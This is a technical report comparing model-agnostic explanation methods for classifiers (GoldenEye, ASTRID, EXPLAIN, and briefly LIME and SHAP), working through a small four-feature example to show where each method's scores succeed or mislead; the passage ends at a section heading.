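# Explaining black-box classifiers: GoldenEye, EXPLAIN, LIME and SHAP compared

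## Black-box classifiers and the questions an explanation can answer

GoldenEye, EXPLAIN, LIME and SHAP, published between 2008 and 2017, are methods for explaining a classifier's output without looking inside it. All four change the classifier's inputs and record the resulting outputs, but they do not all answer the same question. GoldenEye shuffles columns of data to find out which inputs the classifier uses together. EXPLAIN hides one input value at a time, LIME fits a simple model around a single prediction, and SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs by a rule from game theory.

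### Classifiers and black boxes

A classifier assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, for example a tissue sample to "benign" or "malignant". Zeev-Ben-Mordehai, Duivesteijn and Pechenizkiy (2018), in *Controversy Rules*, define it as a function that labels every possible combination of input values. The input variables are the classifier's features (called "attributes" in the older papers), and one complete set of feature values is an instance. A learning algorithm usually builds the function from past cases with known classes.

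Many classifiers calculate a probability for each class and then use it to choose a label. With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, a patient with a predicted probability of illness of 0.98 and a patient with 0.51 both get the label "ill". If changing one feature lowers the first patient's probability from 0.98 to 0.60, the label stays the same, so a method that records only labels does not detect the change. GoldenEye uses only labels, while the other three methods usually use probabilities. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) note in *Explaining by Removing* that a method can also explain the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), instead of the probability p. An increase of 0.01 in probability adds 0.04 to the log-odds when starting from 0.50, but 0.70 when starting from 0.98.

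Some classifiers need no separate explanation because a person can read them. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) lists decision trees, rules and linear models as the kinds researchers generally recognise as readable. A decision tree applies a sequence of tests ("is the income below 20,000?") that ends in a class, and each path through it is an if-then rule. Larger trees and rule sets are harder to read, so many of the works in the survey measure a model's complexity by the depth of the tree or the number of rules.

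A random forest consists of many such trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data, and the trees vote. With 500 trees of depth ten, the forest can hold up to 512,000 rules, 500 of which apply to any one instance, and many of those predict different classes. A neural network has no rules to list. It multiplies the features by weights, adds the products, applies a nonlinear function to the sums and repeats this layer after layer. Even a small network with 20 features and two inner layers of 100 units has about 12,000 weights. No single weight shows how a given feature affects the output, and the same feature can raise the output for one instance and lower it for another.

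Other systems are unreadable because they are secret. Guidotti and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score for an offender's risk of reoffending. The owner of a random forest and someone with access only to a secret score are in a similar position, because both can submit inputs and look at outputs. A black box is a model that people use only in this way. An explanation method is model-agnostic if it needs only to submit inputs and see outputs, so it can be used on a forest, a network or a secret score.

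### The example classifier

This report compares the methods on one small classifier from *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances*, the 2008 paper in which Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko introduced EXPLAIN. The classifier has four yes/no features, A1 to A4. It outputs 1 when A1 = 1 and A2 = A3, and 0 otherwise. A4 has no effect on the output, and all 16 inputs are equally likely. Each input is one row of the example's data, and the 16 rows fall into four groups:

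| A1 | A2 and A3 | Number of rows | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | equal | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | different | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | equal | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | different | 4 | 0 |

Every method will explain the same two instances. The instance (1,0,0,1) gets class 1, because A1 is 1 and A2 equals A3. The instance (0,0,1,0) gets class 0 and fails both conditions. Since the rule is known, anyone can check an explanation against it, which is not possible with a real black box.

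### Four questions that people confuse

A rejected loan applicant wants to know which of her details led to the refusal. She needs a local explanation, which accounts for a single prediction. This is usually a feature attribution, which assigns each feature a number for its contribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, stress that these numbers always depend on a point of comparison. In the example, the input (1,0,0,1) gets class 1 and the average output over all 16 inputs is 1/4, so relative to the average, a difference of 3/4 is distributed among the features. Relative to (0,0,0,0) the difference is 1, and relative to (1,1,1,1), which also gets class 1, it is 0.

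The bank's auditors, by contrast, want to know which features matter over the whole dataset, which requires a global explanation. The best-known tool is permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, according to *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on software for such measures. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) defines it as the drop in a model's score after one feature's values are randomly shuffled. On the example classifier, shuffling A1 lowers the accuracy by 1/4 on average, because the output can change only in the eight rows where A2 equals A3, and there the shuffled value differs from the old one half of the time. The importance of A2 and A3 is also 1/4, and that of A4 is zero. But 1/4 is an average over very different instances. For example, in the eight rows with A1 = 0, changing A2 alone never alters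 the output.

Covert and colleagues also separate global measures that track a model's errors over a dataset from those that track its output. Suppose a classifier uses a meaningless pattern in customer numbers that doesn't improve its accuracy. Shuffling that column may change many predictions but leave the accuracy the same, because about as many predictions become right as become wrong.

Neither kind of number shows which features the classifier uses together. In the example, A2 alone carries no information about the output, which is 1 in a quarter of the rows with A2 = 0 and in a quarter of the rows with A2 = 1. The same is true of A3, so the two matter only jointly. Permutation importance does not reveal this, since it gives A1, A2 and A3 the same score. A joint effect like this, which is not the sum of separate effects, is called an interaction. Before GoldenEye, randomisation tests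 could detect that a classifier used interactions but, according to *A Peek into the Black Box* (Henelius, Puolamäki and colleagues, 2014), did not identify the features involved.

A doctor who reads that walking speed is the most important feature in a model of dementia risk may draw a fourth kind of conclusion, that walking faster would lower the risk. This is a claim about what causes dementia, and it needs evidence beyond an explanation of the model.

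Research papers do not always make clear which question they address. *Position* (2026) reports a survey of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, which used a language model to collect the statistics. It found that 77% of the papers proposed a new method, and only 11% contained any formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. Readers can therefore seldom check a method against an exact statement of its goal, although a paper without a formal definition may still state its aim clearly in words.

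### Explaining the model and explaining the domain

In 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko distinguished two levels of explanation. A model-level explanation makes the prediction process of one particular model transparent. A domain-level explanation would give the true causal relations between the features and the outcome, which they considered normally out of reach except in artificial domains where those relations are known in advance. They added that a model-level explanation can be correct even when the prediction is wrong, because it describes how the model arrived at that prediction. They expected better models to bring model-level explanations closer to domain-level ones.

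For many purposes the model level matters most. Guidotti and colleagues describe the case of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, which used a program to screen applicants in the 1970s and 1980s. The application forms did not mention ethnicity, but the program inferred it from surnames and places of birth and lowered the chances of applicants from ethnic minorities. To discover this, an investigator needs to know how the program uses surnames but does not need to know what makes a good doctor.

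Accuracy does not close the gap between the levels as far as the 2008 paper might suggest. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, define the causal effect of a feature X on an outcome Y as

E[Y | do(X = +1)] − E[Y | do(X = −1)].

A feature's causal effect is the difference between the average outcome when someone sets the feature to a high value and the average outcome when someone sets it to a low one, with the feature rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Researchers built small simulations with known causes, trained a model on data from each, and compared the causal effects with the importance that TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree-based models, assigned to the features. In one simulation the outcome causes the feature, much as an infection causes a fever. The feature then predicts the outcome well and gets a high importance, but changing it does not affect the outcome.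 In another, X1 affects Y only through X2. X1 adds little to the predictions of a model that already includes X2, so it gets a low importance, although changing X1 would have a large effect on Y.

TreeSHAP made no mistake in either world, since the model did rely on the features in that way. A reader would be mistaken, though, to treat the ranking as a list of things to change. The data alone do not settle which features are causes either. Flaxman and colleagues estimate causal effects with a neural network trained on artificial datasets with known causes, the one kind of domain that Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko had exempted. When several causal structures fit the data equally well, the network is meant to return an average over them, weighted by the assumptions built into its training. *Feature salience* (2026) locates the limit in the classifier itself, because models normally cannot distinguish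 a feature that causes the target from one that results from it or shares a hidden cause with it. An explanation of such a model cannot distinguish them either.

Some applied studies distinguish predictors from causes. *An AI-driven model for risk stratification and prototype intervention mapping*, a study of cognitive decline, used SHAP to rank features such as gait speed and the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. It treats them as predictors and explicitly not as causes, because nobody had manipulated them in an experiment. It would be easy to mistake them for causes, since the study also links features that people can change, such as gait speed, to existing treatment recommendations.

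*Rule of Thumb* (2026) tried to estimate how often researchers use explanations of a model to draw conclusions about the world. A language model selected 111 of 1,151 scientific articles from a database search, and a manual check found that 56 of these used explanation methods for scientific discovery, 39 of them with SHAP. The 56 articles are 4.9% of the search results. This share is a lower bound because the filter may have missed papers, and it applies only to articles that matched search terms about explainable models. Using an explanation to form a hypothesis is legitimate, provided that someone then tests the hypothesis by other means.

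### What it means to remove a feature

All four methods compare how the classifier behaves with and without a piece of information. Covert and colleagues, two of whom had introduced SHAP, found this idea in 26 explanation methods and traced it to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two situations that differ in a single circumstance. Altering an input and recording the output is an experiment on the classifier, not on what the data describe.

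Most classifiers, however, cannot run with a feature missing. The example classifier needs four values, so it has no output for "A1 = 1, A3 = 0, A4 = 1, A2 unknown". Removing a feature therefore means simulating ignorance of its value, which can be done in several ways. One is to replace the value with a fixed one. For the instance (1,0,0,1), replacing A2 with 0 changes nothing, because A2 is already 0, while replacing it with 1 changes the output from 1 to 0. Another is to average the output over the values A2 might have had, which gives 1/2. For the same classifier and instance, the output therefore changes by 0, 1 or 1/2, depending on how A2 is removed.

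Covert and colleagues describe removal in general as a function F(x_S), where S is the set of features that remain known and x_S their values. F must equal the classifier's output when all features are known, and it must not depend on the values of features outside S. Averaging meets both conditions, but one can draw the replacement values either regardless of the known features or so that they fit the known features. In the example, both choices give the same result because the features are independent of each other.

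Another option is to train a new classifier without the feature. This avoids invented inputs, but the new classifier may compensate by relying more on a related feature, in which case its behaviour reveals little about the original classifier. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, because each subset of features needs a separate classifier. Four features have 16 subsets, and 20 features have more than a million.

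Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko published EXPLAIN in 2008. In 2010, Erik Štrumbelj and Kononenko published the mature form of IME (Interactions-based Method for Explanation), a forerunner of SHAP. An early version of IME used separately trained models, but the mature form averages over replacement values and needs no retraining. GoldenEye came from Henelius and colleagues in 2014, LIME from Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin in 2016, and SHAP from Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee in 2017.

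## GoldenEye: shuffling features to find which are used together

Permutation importance shuffles one column of data at a time, whereas GoldenEye shuffles all the columns at once while keeping some of them together, and measures how many predictions stay the same. If separating A2 from A3 in the example classifier changes many predictions and shuffling them as a pair changes few, the classifier uses the two together. Henelius and colleagues treat finding such groups of features as an optimisation problem.

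### Shuffling single columns and blocks of columns

In permutation importance, the score of feature j is

I_j = s − (1/N)(s_{1,j} + … + s_{N,j}),

where s is the model's score on the intact data and s_{k,j} is its score after the k-th random shuffle of column j. The result of a single shuffle depends on chance, so users average over several. *The miniJPAS survey quasar selection V* (2025), which combines several classifiers to pick out quasars in a sky survey, used N = 10.

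The features in that study were strongly correlated, which makes single-column scores misleading. For example, the confidences that one classifier assigns to the possible classes add up to 1, so if the researchers shuffle one, the others still determine its original value. They therefore shuffled all of a classifier's outputs as one block. *Machine Learning methods to estimate observational properties of galaxy clusters* (2022) objects more broadly that the method considers only individual features, and instead uses a greedy search over combinations of features.

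Block shuffling is still used, for example in *Quaternion Nondecimated Wavelet Descriptors for Multiclass Breast Histology Classification* (2026), a study of tissue images. The study applies the same permutation of the test images to every column in a feature group, which preserves the relations within the group but breaks the group's link with the labels. Shuffling the features that describe diagonal patterns lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the separate classes, by about 13 percentage points. Shuffling the features for the most influential single scale of detail lowered it by about 8 points.

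A block's score measures how much the block matters, not whether its features are used together. In the example, shuffling A2 and A3 as a block lowers accuracy by 1/4, no more than shuffling either one alone. Shuffling A1 and A2 as a block lowers it by 3/8, although the rule compares A2 with A3 and never with A1. Ranking pairs by block importance would therefore put the wrong pair first. Both studies also needed blocks chosen beforehand, whereas GoldenEye searches for them.

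### A test that detects dependence but does not locate it

GoldenEye took its way of shuffling from work on statistical tests. In *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, Ojala and Garriga (2010) studied two such tests. The first, already used extensively in computational biology, shuffles the class labels to check whether the classifier has found any real class structure in the data. The second, which was new, shuffles each feature separately within each class to check whether the classifier exploits dependence between features.

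Shuffling a feature's values within a class does not change how often each value occurs in that class, so each feature keeps the information it carries about the class on its own. Only the relations between features are lost. If the classifier performs clearly worse on the shuffled data, it must have relied on those relations.

In the example, A2 and A3 are both 0 in half of the class-1 rows and both 1 in the other half. After each is shuffled separately, they still contain as many zeros as ones, but they match in only half of the rows on average. Some class-0 rows also end up with the class-1 pattern, and the expected accuracy over all 16 rows falls from 1 to 0.75. The drop shows that the classifier uses some dependence between features. But a classifier that outputs 1 when A3 = 1 and A1 = A2 would produce the same drop, so the test cannot distinguish the two classifiers.

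### The GoldenEye permutation and fidelity

GoldenEye locates the dependence by shuffling some features together and others apart. A grouping S divides the features into sets so that every feature belongs to exactly one set. Let X be a data matrix with n rows and m columns, and let C(i) be the class of row i. For each column j, GoldenEye draws a random permutation π_j of the row numbers and builds a new matrix

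X^S(i, j) = X(π_j(i), j),

so row i receives its value of feature j from row π_j(i). Henelius, Puolamäki and Ukkonen (2016), in *Finding Statistically Significant Attribute Interactions*, state two constraints on these permutations:

- C(i) = C(π_j(i)), which means that values move only between rows of the same class.
- If features j and j′ are in the same group, then π_j = π_j′, which means that their values move together.

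The rows (1,0,0,1) and (1,1,1,0) are both in class 1. If A2 and A3 are in different groups, the rows may swap their A2 values but keep their A3 values, which produces (1,1,0,1) and (1,0,1,0), both with output 0. If A2 and A3 are in the same group, the rows swap both values together, which produces (1,1,1,1) and (1,0,0,0), both with output 1.

The measure of damage is fidelity, the share of predictions that stay the same after shuffling:

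fid(S) = (1/n) · (number of rows i where f(X^S(i,·)) = f(X(i,·))).

Here f is the classifier and X(i,·) is all of row i. Fidelity counts unchanged predictions equally whether they are right or wrong, which suits a method meant to describe the classifier. The next table gives the expected fidelity of four groupings of the example's features. A4 can be in any group without affecting the result.

| Features kept together | Class-1 rows that keep their output | Class-0 rows that keep their output | Expected fidelity |
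|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 5/6 | 0.75 |
| A1 and A2 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 0.75 |
| A2 and A3 | all | 8/9 | 0.917 |
| A1, A2 and A3 | all | all | 1 |

The value is 0.917 rather than 1 because some outputs change among the 12 rows of class 0. A1 is 1 in four of these rows, and A2 equals A3 in another four, but no row has both properties. When A1 is shuffled separately from the pair A2 and A3, each row has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of getting both, which changes its output to 1. The outputs of the four class-1 rows don't change, since A1 is 1 and A2 equals A3 in all of them. On average, (4 + 12 × 8/9)/16 = 0.917 of the outputs stay the same.

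Keeping A2 and A3 together recovers two thirds of the fidelity lost under complete separation, while keeping A1 and A2 together recovers none. Permutation importance could not show this difference between the pairs.

### The search for groups

With four features a program can try all 15 groupings. Ten features have 115,975 groupings and 16 features have more than ten billion, so GoldenEye uses a greedy search, which takes the best available step each time without looking further ahead. On a 2014 conference poster, Henelius and colleagues describe a search from the top down:

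1. Put every feature in a group of its own, shuffle, and record the fidelity as the baseline, Delta.
2. Starting from a single group, release the feature whose separation lowers fidelity the least.
3. If fidelity falls below Delta, store the group just found and start over with the current grouping. Otherwise release another feature.
4. When the grouping is final, test which singletons, the features that ended up alone, can go.

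In the example, the search begins with all four features together and a fidelity of 1. Releasing A4 does not lower the fidelity, so the search releases it first. Of the next possible releases, A1 would lower the expected fidelity to 0.917, while A2 or A3 would lower it to 0.75. The search therefore releases A1, leaving A2 and A3.

The grouping depends on the threshold, Delta. The poster sets Delta to the fidelity with all features separate, which is 0.75. Separating A2 from A3 lowers the expected fidelity to exactly 0.75, not below it, so applying the rule literally would store no group. In practice, a program estimates fidelity from random shuffles, so small chance differences would decide the tie. Any threshold between 0.75 and 0.917 gives the group {A2, A3} with A1 alone. A threshold above 0.917 keeps A1 in the group too.

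Both answers are defensible, because the rule compares A2 with A3 and combines the result with A1. But a user who sees only the final grouping cannot tell that A1 is tied less closely to the others, or that a slightly different threshold would have changed its group. The fidelities of the successive groupings, here 1, 1, 0.917 and 0.75, are more informative than the final grouping alone.

### True classes or predicted classes

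A row's true label can differ from the label the classifier predicts, and descriptions of GoldenEye disagree about which one defines the row's class. Zeev-Ben-Mordehai and colleagues describe GoldenEye as shuffling feature values among rows with the same predicted label. In 2016, Henelius and colleagues defined the permutation using the dataset's own class labels and presented it as the one from the 2014 method.

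Fidelity depends on whether rows are shuffled within predicted classes or within true classes. Suppose that a classifier is right for 90% of the rows in each of two classes, and that all its features are in one group, so shuffling moves whole rows and keeps every relation between features. Shuffling within predicted classes gives each row the values of a row with the same prediction, so fidelity is 1. Shuffling within true classes lets a row keep its prediction with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Fidelity falls to that value solely because of the classifier's errors.

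Predicted classes suit GoldenEye's purpose better because fidelity then falls only when shuffling breaks a relation between features. ASTRID, a later method, is better suited to true classes because it needs them to train new classifiers. The example classifier makes no errors, so both choices give the same numbers.

### What the groups mean

Henelius and colleagues say that features interact when they depend on each other within a class. Interaction usually means a joint effect beyond the sum of separate effects, and features can meet one definition without meeting the other. For example, a classifier with two yes/no features might output 1 when A1 + A2 ≥ 1. Its score is a sum, so the features do not interact in the usual sense. But three of the four possible inputs are in class 1, and each feature is 0 in one of the three. Shuffling the features separately within that class therefore produces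 (0,0), which is in class 0, with probability 1/9. Expected fidelity is (3 × 8/9 + 1)/4 = 0.917, the same as for the example classifier when A1 is shuffled separately from A2 and A3.

Fidelity is lost because the classifier turns a score into a label. Within class 1, a low value of one feature implies a high value of the other, and shuffling breaks this relation. A small loss of fidelity is therefore weak evidence that the classifier computes anything more complicated than a sum. Shuffling correlated features separately can also produce inputs that could not occur, for which the classifier's outputs are unpredictable.

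Within-class shuffling cannot detect the importance of a feature that determines the class by itself. If a classifier outputs 1 exactly when A1 = 1, then A1 is always 1 in class 1 and always 0 in class 0. Shuffling A1 within a class exchanges identical values, so every grouping has a fidelity of 1. This result correctly shows that A1 does not need a partner, but it does not distinguish A1 from a feature that the classifier ignores. Ordinary permutation importance does distinguish them, because shuffling A1 over the whole dataset would change about half of the predictions if the classes are balanced.

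The poster does not specify how the pruning step shuffles singletons, which determines whether it keeps such a feature. The step would discard A1, the only feature that matters, if it shuffles within classes, but would keep it if it shuffles over the whole dataset.

Shuffling over the whole dataset would also give the right result for the example classifier. Suppose the search has ended with {A2, A3}, A1 and A4, at a fidelity of 0.917. Shuffling A4 across all rows leaves fidelity unchanged, so A4 can be removed. Shuffling A1 across all rows gives it a value of 1 in half the rows of each class, which lowers fidelity to 0.75, so A1 must be kept.

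In *Feature Selection and Classification Using Ensembles of Genetic Programs*, Ivert, Aranha and Iba (2015) shuffle features both within and between classes. Their method labels each feature as irrelevant, predictive independently of other features, or predictive in dependence on them. If a feature determines the class by itself, shuffling it matters between classes but not within them, so using both shuffles can distinguish it from an irrelevant feature. They confirmed on artificial datasets with known dependencies that the method could tell independent from dependent features. Unlike GoldenEye, it classifies features one by one and does not form groups.

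### The 2014 experiments and GoldenEye++

In their 2014 experiments, Henelius and colleagues tested GoldenEye on two synthetic and 26 real datasets, with classifiers from 15 common learning algorithms. They concluded that the feature groupings reflect the assumptions of each type of classifier and can show which classifiers treat the same dataset similarly. The groupings may differ even between equally accurate classifiers.

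The synthetic datasets allow the stricter check because the researchers know which features belong together. For a black box trained on real data, they have no known grouping to compare with. If the groupings match a learning algorithm's assumptions, that makes the result plausible, but individual groups may still be wrong.

A second version, GoldenEye++, followed in 2015. Zeev-Ben-Mordehai and colleagues describe both versions as shuffling columns within a predicted label and measuring how the labels change. Henelius and Puolamäki, who co-authored GoldenEye, later co-authored *Explaining any black box model using real data* (Björklund, Henelius and colleagues, 2023).

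### ASTRID: training new classifiers on shuffled data

GoldenEye describes one fixed classifier. That classifier may have learned accidental patterns in its training data, and GoldenEye would report these along with the real ones. ASTRID (Automatic STRucture IDentification) uses the same permutation to find out which relations in the data a classifier needs to learn. Henelius, Puolamäki and Ukkonen (2017), in *Interpreting Classifiers through Attribute Interactions in Datasets*, ask whether the data could have come from a distribution of the form

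P(X | C; S) = ∏ P(X_G | C), with one factor for each group G in S.

X_G stands for the features in group G. The equation means that, within each class, features in different groups are independent. If it holds, shuffling the groups separately destroys no real structure, and a classifier trained on the shuffled data should do as well as one trained on the original.

ASTRID therefore trains a classifier on the original data and records its accuracy a₀ on separate, unshuffled test data. It then creates 250 shuffled copies of the training data, trains a classifier of the same type on each, and measures their accuracies on the same test data. The 5% and 95% quantiles of these accuracies form an interval, and a grouping is valid if the upper end of the interval is at least a₀. ASTRID uses its own greedy search to look for valid groupings and reports the one it finds with the most groups. This replaces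 the GoldenEye threshold with a comparison that accounts for random variation.

The 2016 version of ASTRID used a p-value in place of the interval. With R shuffled copies, Henelius and colleagues calculate

p = (1 + number of copies with accuracy at least a₀) / (1 + R),

and a small p means that separating the groups broke something the classifier needed. When every feature has its own group, this is closely related to Ojala and Garriga's test.

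Retraining changes the answer in this example. Suppose the data contain many copies of the 16 rows, and the learning algorithm picks the more frequent class for each combination of feature values. Shuffling A1 separately from the pair {A2, A3} gives some class-0 rows the pattern of class 1 (A1 = 1 and A2 = A3), but real class-1 rows with that pattern outnumber them three to one. The algorithm therefore still learns the correct rule, and its accuracy on unshuffled data is 1. Shuffling A2 and A3 separately as well lowers accuracy to 0.75. ASTRID would thus report {A2, A3} as a group and A1 and A4 each alone, whereas GoldenEye's answer depended on the threshold.

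However, ASTRID's grouping does not describe the data exactly. In class 0, A1 = 1 never occurs together with A2 = A3, so A1 is not independent of the pair within that class. The new classifier can predict correctly without this relation, so its accuracy does not reveal it. Henelius and colleagues warn that the test can fail to reject a false grouping when the classifier is poor at detecting the missing structure. Their extreme case is naive Bayes, which assumes that features are independent within each class and so does equally well with any grouping, whatever structure the data have.

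Henelius and colleagues first tested ASTRID on 1,000 synthetic data points with four features. Features 1 and 2 were informative only together, feature 3 carried some information alone, and feature 4 was noise. ASTRID found the correct grouping with a support vector machine, which separates classes by a boundary that may be curved, and with a random forest. With naive Bayes, every grouping was valid, as expected.

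They then applied it to ten real datasets. On a diabetes dataset with eight features, both kinds of classifier did as well when every feature was shuffled separately, so neither needed dependence between features within a class. Ojala and Garriga's test gave the same result, with p-values of 0.59 and 0.89. On a chess endgame dataset with 36 features, the support vector machine needed only one group of four features, while the random forest needed a group of 21. The support vector machine was slightly more accurate after training on shuffled data (92.2% at the lower end of the interval) than on the original data (91.7%), which suggests that some relations in the original data had made it less accurate.

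The most readable result comes from a dataset of votes in the United States Congress, with yes/no positions on 16 issues. For a support vector machine trained to tell Republicans from Democrats, ASTRID found one group of nine issues and seven singletons. The group includes aid to El Salvador, aid to the Nicaraguan contras, the MX missile, a ban on anti-satellite tests, crime, and religious groups in schools. The singletons include immigration, education spending, a freeze on physicians' fees, and duty-free exports. Henelius and colleagues interpret the group as roughly military and foreign policy together with economic and social issues, and the singletons as mostly domestic economic and export issues.

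The evidence for this exact division is thin. After removing incomplete records, the researchers had 232 people and used a quarter of them, 58 people, to calculate the interval. The original accuracy was 0.931, or 54 correct out of 58, and the interval for the shuffled data ran from 0.897 to 0.931, or from 52 to 54 correct. The upper end only just reached the original accuracy, so ASTRID would have rejected the grouping if that end had been one correct prediction lower. Henelius and colleagues also note that the algorithm is random and its groupings are not necessarily unique. There is good evidence that the support vector machine used relations among several issues, since Ojala and Garriga's test gave a p-value that rounds to 0.00, but it is much less certain which nine issues belong to the group.

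## EXPLAIN: hiding one feature value at a time

GoldenEye's groups describe a classifier's behaviour over a whole dataset, so they cannot show why one particular instance got its class. EXPLAIN works on a single instance and gives each of its features a score. It hides one value, records how much the predicted probability moves, and restores the value before hiding the next. For an instance x, a class y and a feature A_i, the score comes from the prediction difference

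p(y | x) − p(y | x \ A_i).

The first term is the probability the classifier gives to class y when it has every feature value, and the second is the probability when only the value of A_i is hidden. The value supports y if the difference is positive, because hiding the value lowers the probability of y, and counts against y if the difference is negative.

### Simulating a hidden value

To simulate ignorance of a value, EXPLAIN puts each possible value of A_i into the instance in turn and averages the predictions, weighting each one by how often the value occurs in the data:

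p(y | x \ A_i) ≈ Σ_s p(A_i = a_s) · p(y | x with A_i = a_s).

The weights affect the scores considerably. In the example classifier, A1 is 1 in half of the inputs, so hiding it from (1,0,0,1) lowers the output from 1 to 0.5. If A1 were 1 in 90% of the data, hiding it would lower the output only to 0.9, even though setting A1 to 0 would still change the class. So a common value gets a low score even when the prediction depends on it completely.

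A numerical feature has too many values to try them all, so EXPLAIN divides its range into intervals. It uses the midpoint of each interval as a replacement value and weights it by the share of the data in that interval.

The weights don't depend on the instance's other values, so this is marginal removal. For example, a patient's age may be replaced by 5 while the record still lists a pension. Robnik-Šikonja's manual for the R package ExplainPrediction, *Explanation of Predictions for Classification and Regression Models* (2018), also describes an option to enter a missing value instead of averaging. This is faster, but the result then depends on how well the classifier handles missing values.

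EXPLAIN needs one call to the classifier for the original instance and one for each replacement value. The example takes five calls, since each of the four features has only one other value. With 20 features, each divided into ten intervals, EXPLAIN takes 201 calls. The number of calls grows in proportion to the number of features.

### Three scales for the difference

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko express the change in three ways. In the table, p is the probability with the feature and q is the probability without it.

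| Scale | Formula | Score of A1 in (1,0,0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability difference | p − q | 0.5 |
| Information difference | log₂ p − log₂ q | 0.92 |
| Weight of evidence | log₂(p/(1−p)) − log₂(q/(1−q)) | 4.09 |

Weight of evidence compares odds. It has no finite value when p is 1, because the odds are then infinite, and a Laplace correction deals with this by replacing each probability p with

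(pN + 1)/(N + K),

where N is the number of training instances and K the number of classes. In the example, N is 16 and K is 2. A probability of 1 becomes 17/18, with odds of 17 to 1, and 0.5 stays as it is, with even odds. The score is log₂ 17 − log₂ 1 = 4.09. The information difference in the table uses the same correction, without which it would be exactly 1.

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko prefer weight of evidence, which treats evidence for and against a class symmetrically. Suppose hiding a test result lowers a patient's probability of illness from 0.98 to 0.90. The result contributes 0.12 towards "ill" and −2.32 towards "healthy" on the information scale, but 2.44 and −2.44 on the weight-of-evidence scale. The plain probability difference is also symmetric, but it gives a change near 0 or 1 the same weight as an equal change near 0.5, whereas the log-odds give it more.

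When a classifier is certain, the correction makes the score depend on the size of the training set. With 1,000 training instances instead of 16, the same fall from 1 to 0.5 has a weight of evidence of 9.97. These scores are comparable within one explanation, but not between datasets of different sizes.

### The two instances

| Instance and scale | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0,1), probability difference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
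| (1,0,0,1), weight of evidence | 4.09 | 4.09 | 4.09 | 0 |
| (0,0,1,0), either scale | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For (1,0,0,1), EXPLAIN gives nonzero scores to the three features that matter and zero to the irrelevant one. The scores do not show that A2 and A3 interact. They also do not add up to a meaningful total, since the probability differences sum to 1.5 while the output is only 0.75 above its average.

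For (0,0,1,0), every score is zero. The instance is in class 0 for two separate reasons, because A1 is 0 and A2 differs from A3. Changing any single value leaves at least one of these reasons in place, so the output stays the same and the explanation implies that no feature value matters. The same happens in all four rows with A1 = 0 and A2 ≠ A3, which make up a third of class 0. In the other eight rows of that class, only one reason applies, and EXPLAIN detects it. For example, for (0,0,0,0) it correctly gives A1 a score of 0.5 for class 0 and the other features zero.

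If a loan application had two defects, each sufficient for refusal, both would score zero. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko pointed out this weakness themselves. Robnik-Šikonja (2018), in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, describes it as a failure to detect disjunctions ("this or that is enough") and redundancy among the inputs.

This failure occurs when one feature can stand in for another, which not every interaction allows. For example, a classifier that outputs the parity of three yes/no features (1 if an odd number of them are 1) consists entirely of interaction, yet EXPLAIN gives each feature a score of 0.5, because changing any one of them changes the class. Kononenko, Štrumbelj and colleagues (2013), in *Explanation and Reliability of Individual Predictions*, warn more broadly that hiding single features works for additive models and can mislead when features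 interact. Additive models avoid the problem because a feature's effect is the same whatever the other values are. The group's remedy was IME, which hides subsets of features as well as single ones.

### The 2008 evaluation

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko tested EXPLAIN on five artificial problems with five learning algorithms: naive Bayes, decision trees, nearest neighbours, support vector machines and neural networks. In one problem the features are independent within each class, and in another, called xor, the class is a parity of feature values. In the other three, the classes form groups, a cross and a chessboard, respectively. Because they had written the rules for these problems, they knew the true explanation of every instance and could measure how far EXPLAIN's scores were from it.

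Robnik-Šikonja takes the evaluation as evidence that better models produce better explanations. But the distance compares an explanation with the rule behind the data, not with what the classifier learned. Naive Bayes, for example, cannot learn xor, because it considers each feature separately and no single xor feature carries any information about the class. Even a perfect explanation of its behaviour would therefore be far from the rule. A large distance can come from a poor classifier, a poor explanation or both. A small distance is more informative because it requires both to be good.

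The 2008 paper also includes tests with coarser intervals and with duplicated features. Coarse intervals can distort the score because each midpoint stands for every value in its interval. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the classifier outputs 1 when it exceeds 0.7. The true average output is 0.3. Ten intervals also give 0.3, since three of the ten midpoints lie above 0.7. Four intervals give 0.25, and two give 0.5. For an instance in class 1, the score would be 0.7, 0.75 or 0.5, depending only on how many intervals the user chose.

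What a duplicated feature does depends on the classifier. Add to the example a feature A5 that is an exact copy of A1:

- A decision tree can test A1 and ignore the copy. A1 keeps its score of 0.5 in the class-1 instance, and A5 gets zero.
- A classifier that averages the two copies gives each of them 0.25.
- A classifier that accepts either copy as sufficient gives both of them zero.

Duplicate features harm EXPLAIN's explanations only if the classifier uses them as substitutes for each other. Robnik-Šikonja argues that this is rare. He writes that when redundant features differ in strength, learning selects the stronger one, and that in practice EXPLAIN and IME mostly produce similar explanations. He advises users to compare the two on a sample of instances and to use EXPLAIN, which is faster, if they agree.

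The comparison is sensible, but the argument behind it does not hold for every learning algorithm. Random forest trees usually choose each test from a random subset of the features, so they use a weaker feature when the stronger one is missing from the subset. Neural networks have no step that discards the weaker of two inputs.

### From instances to the whole model

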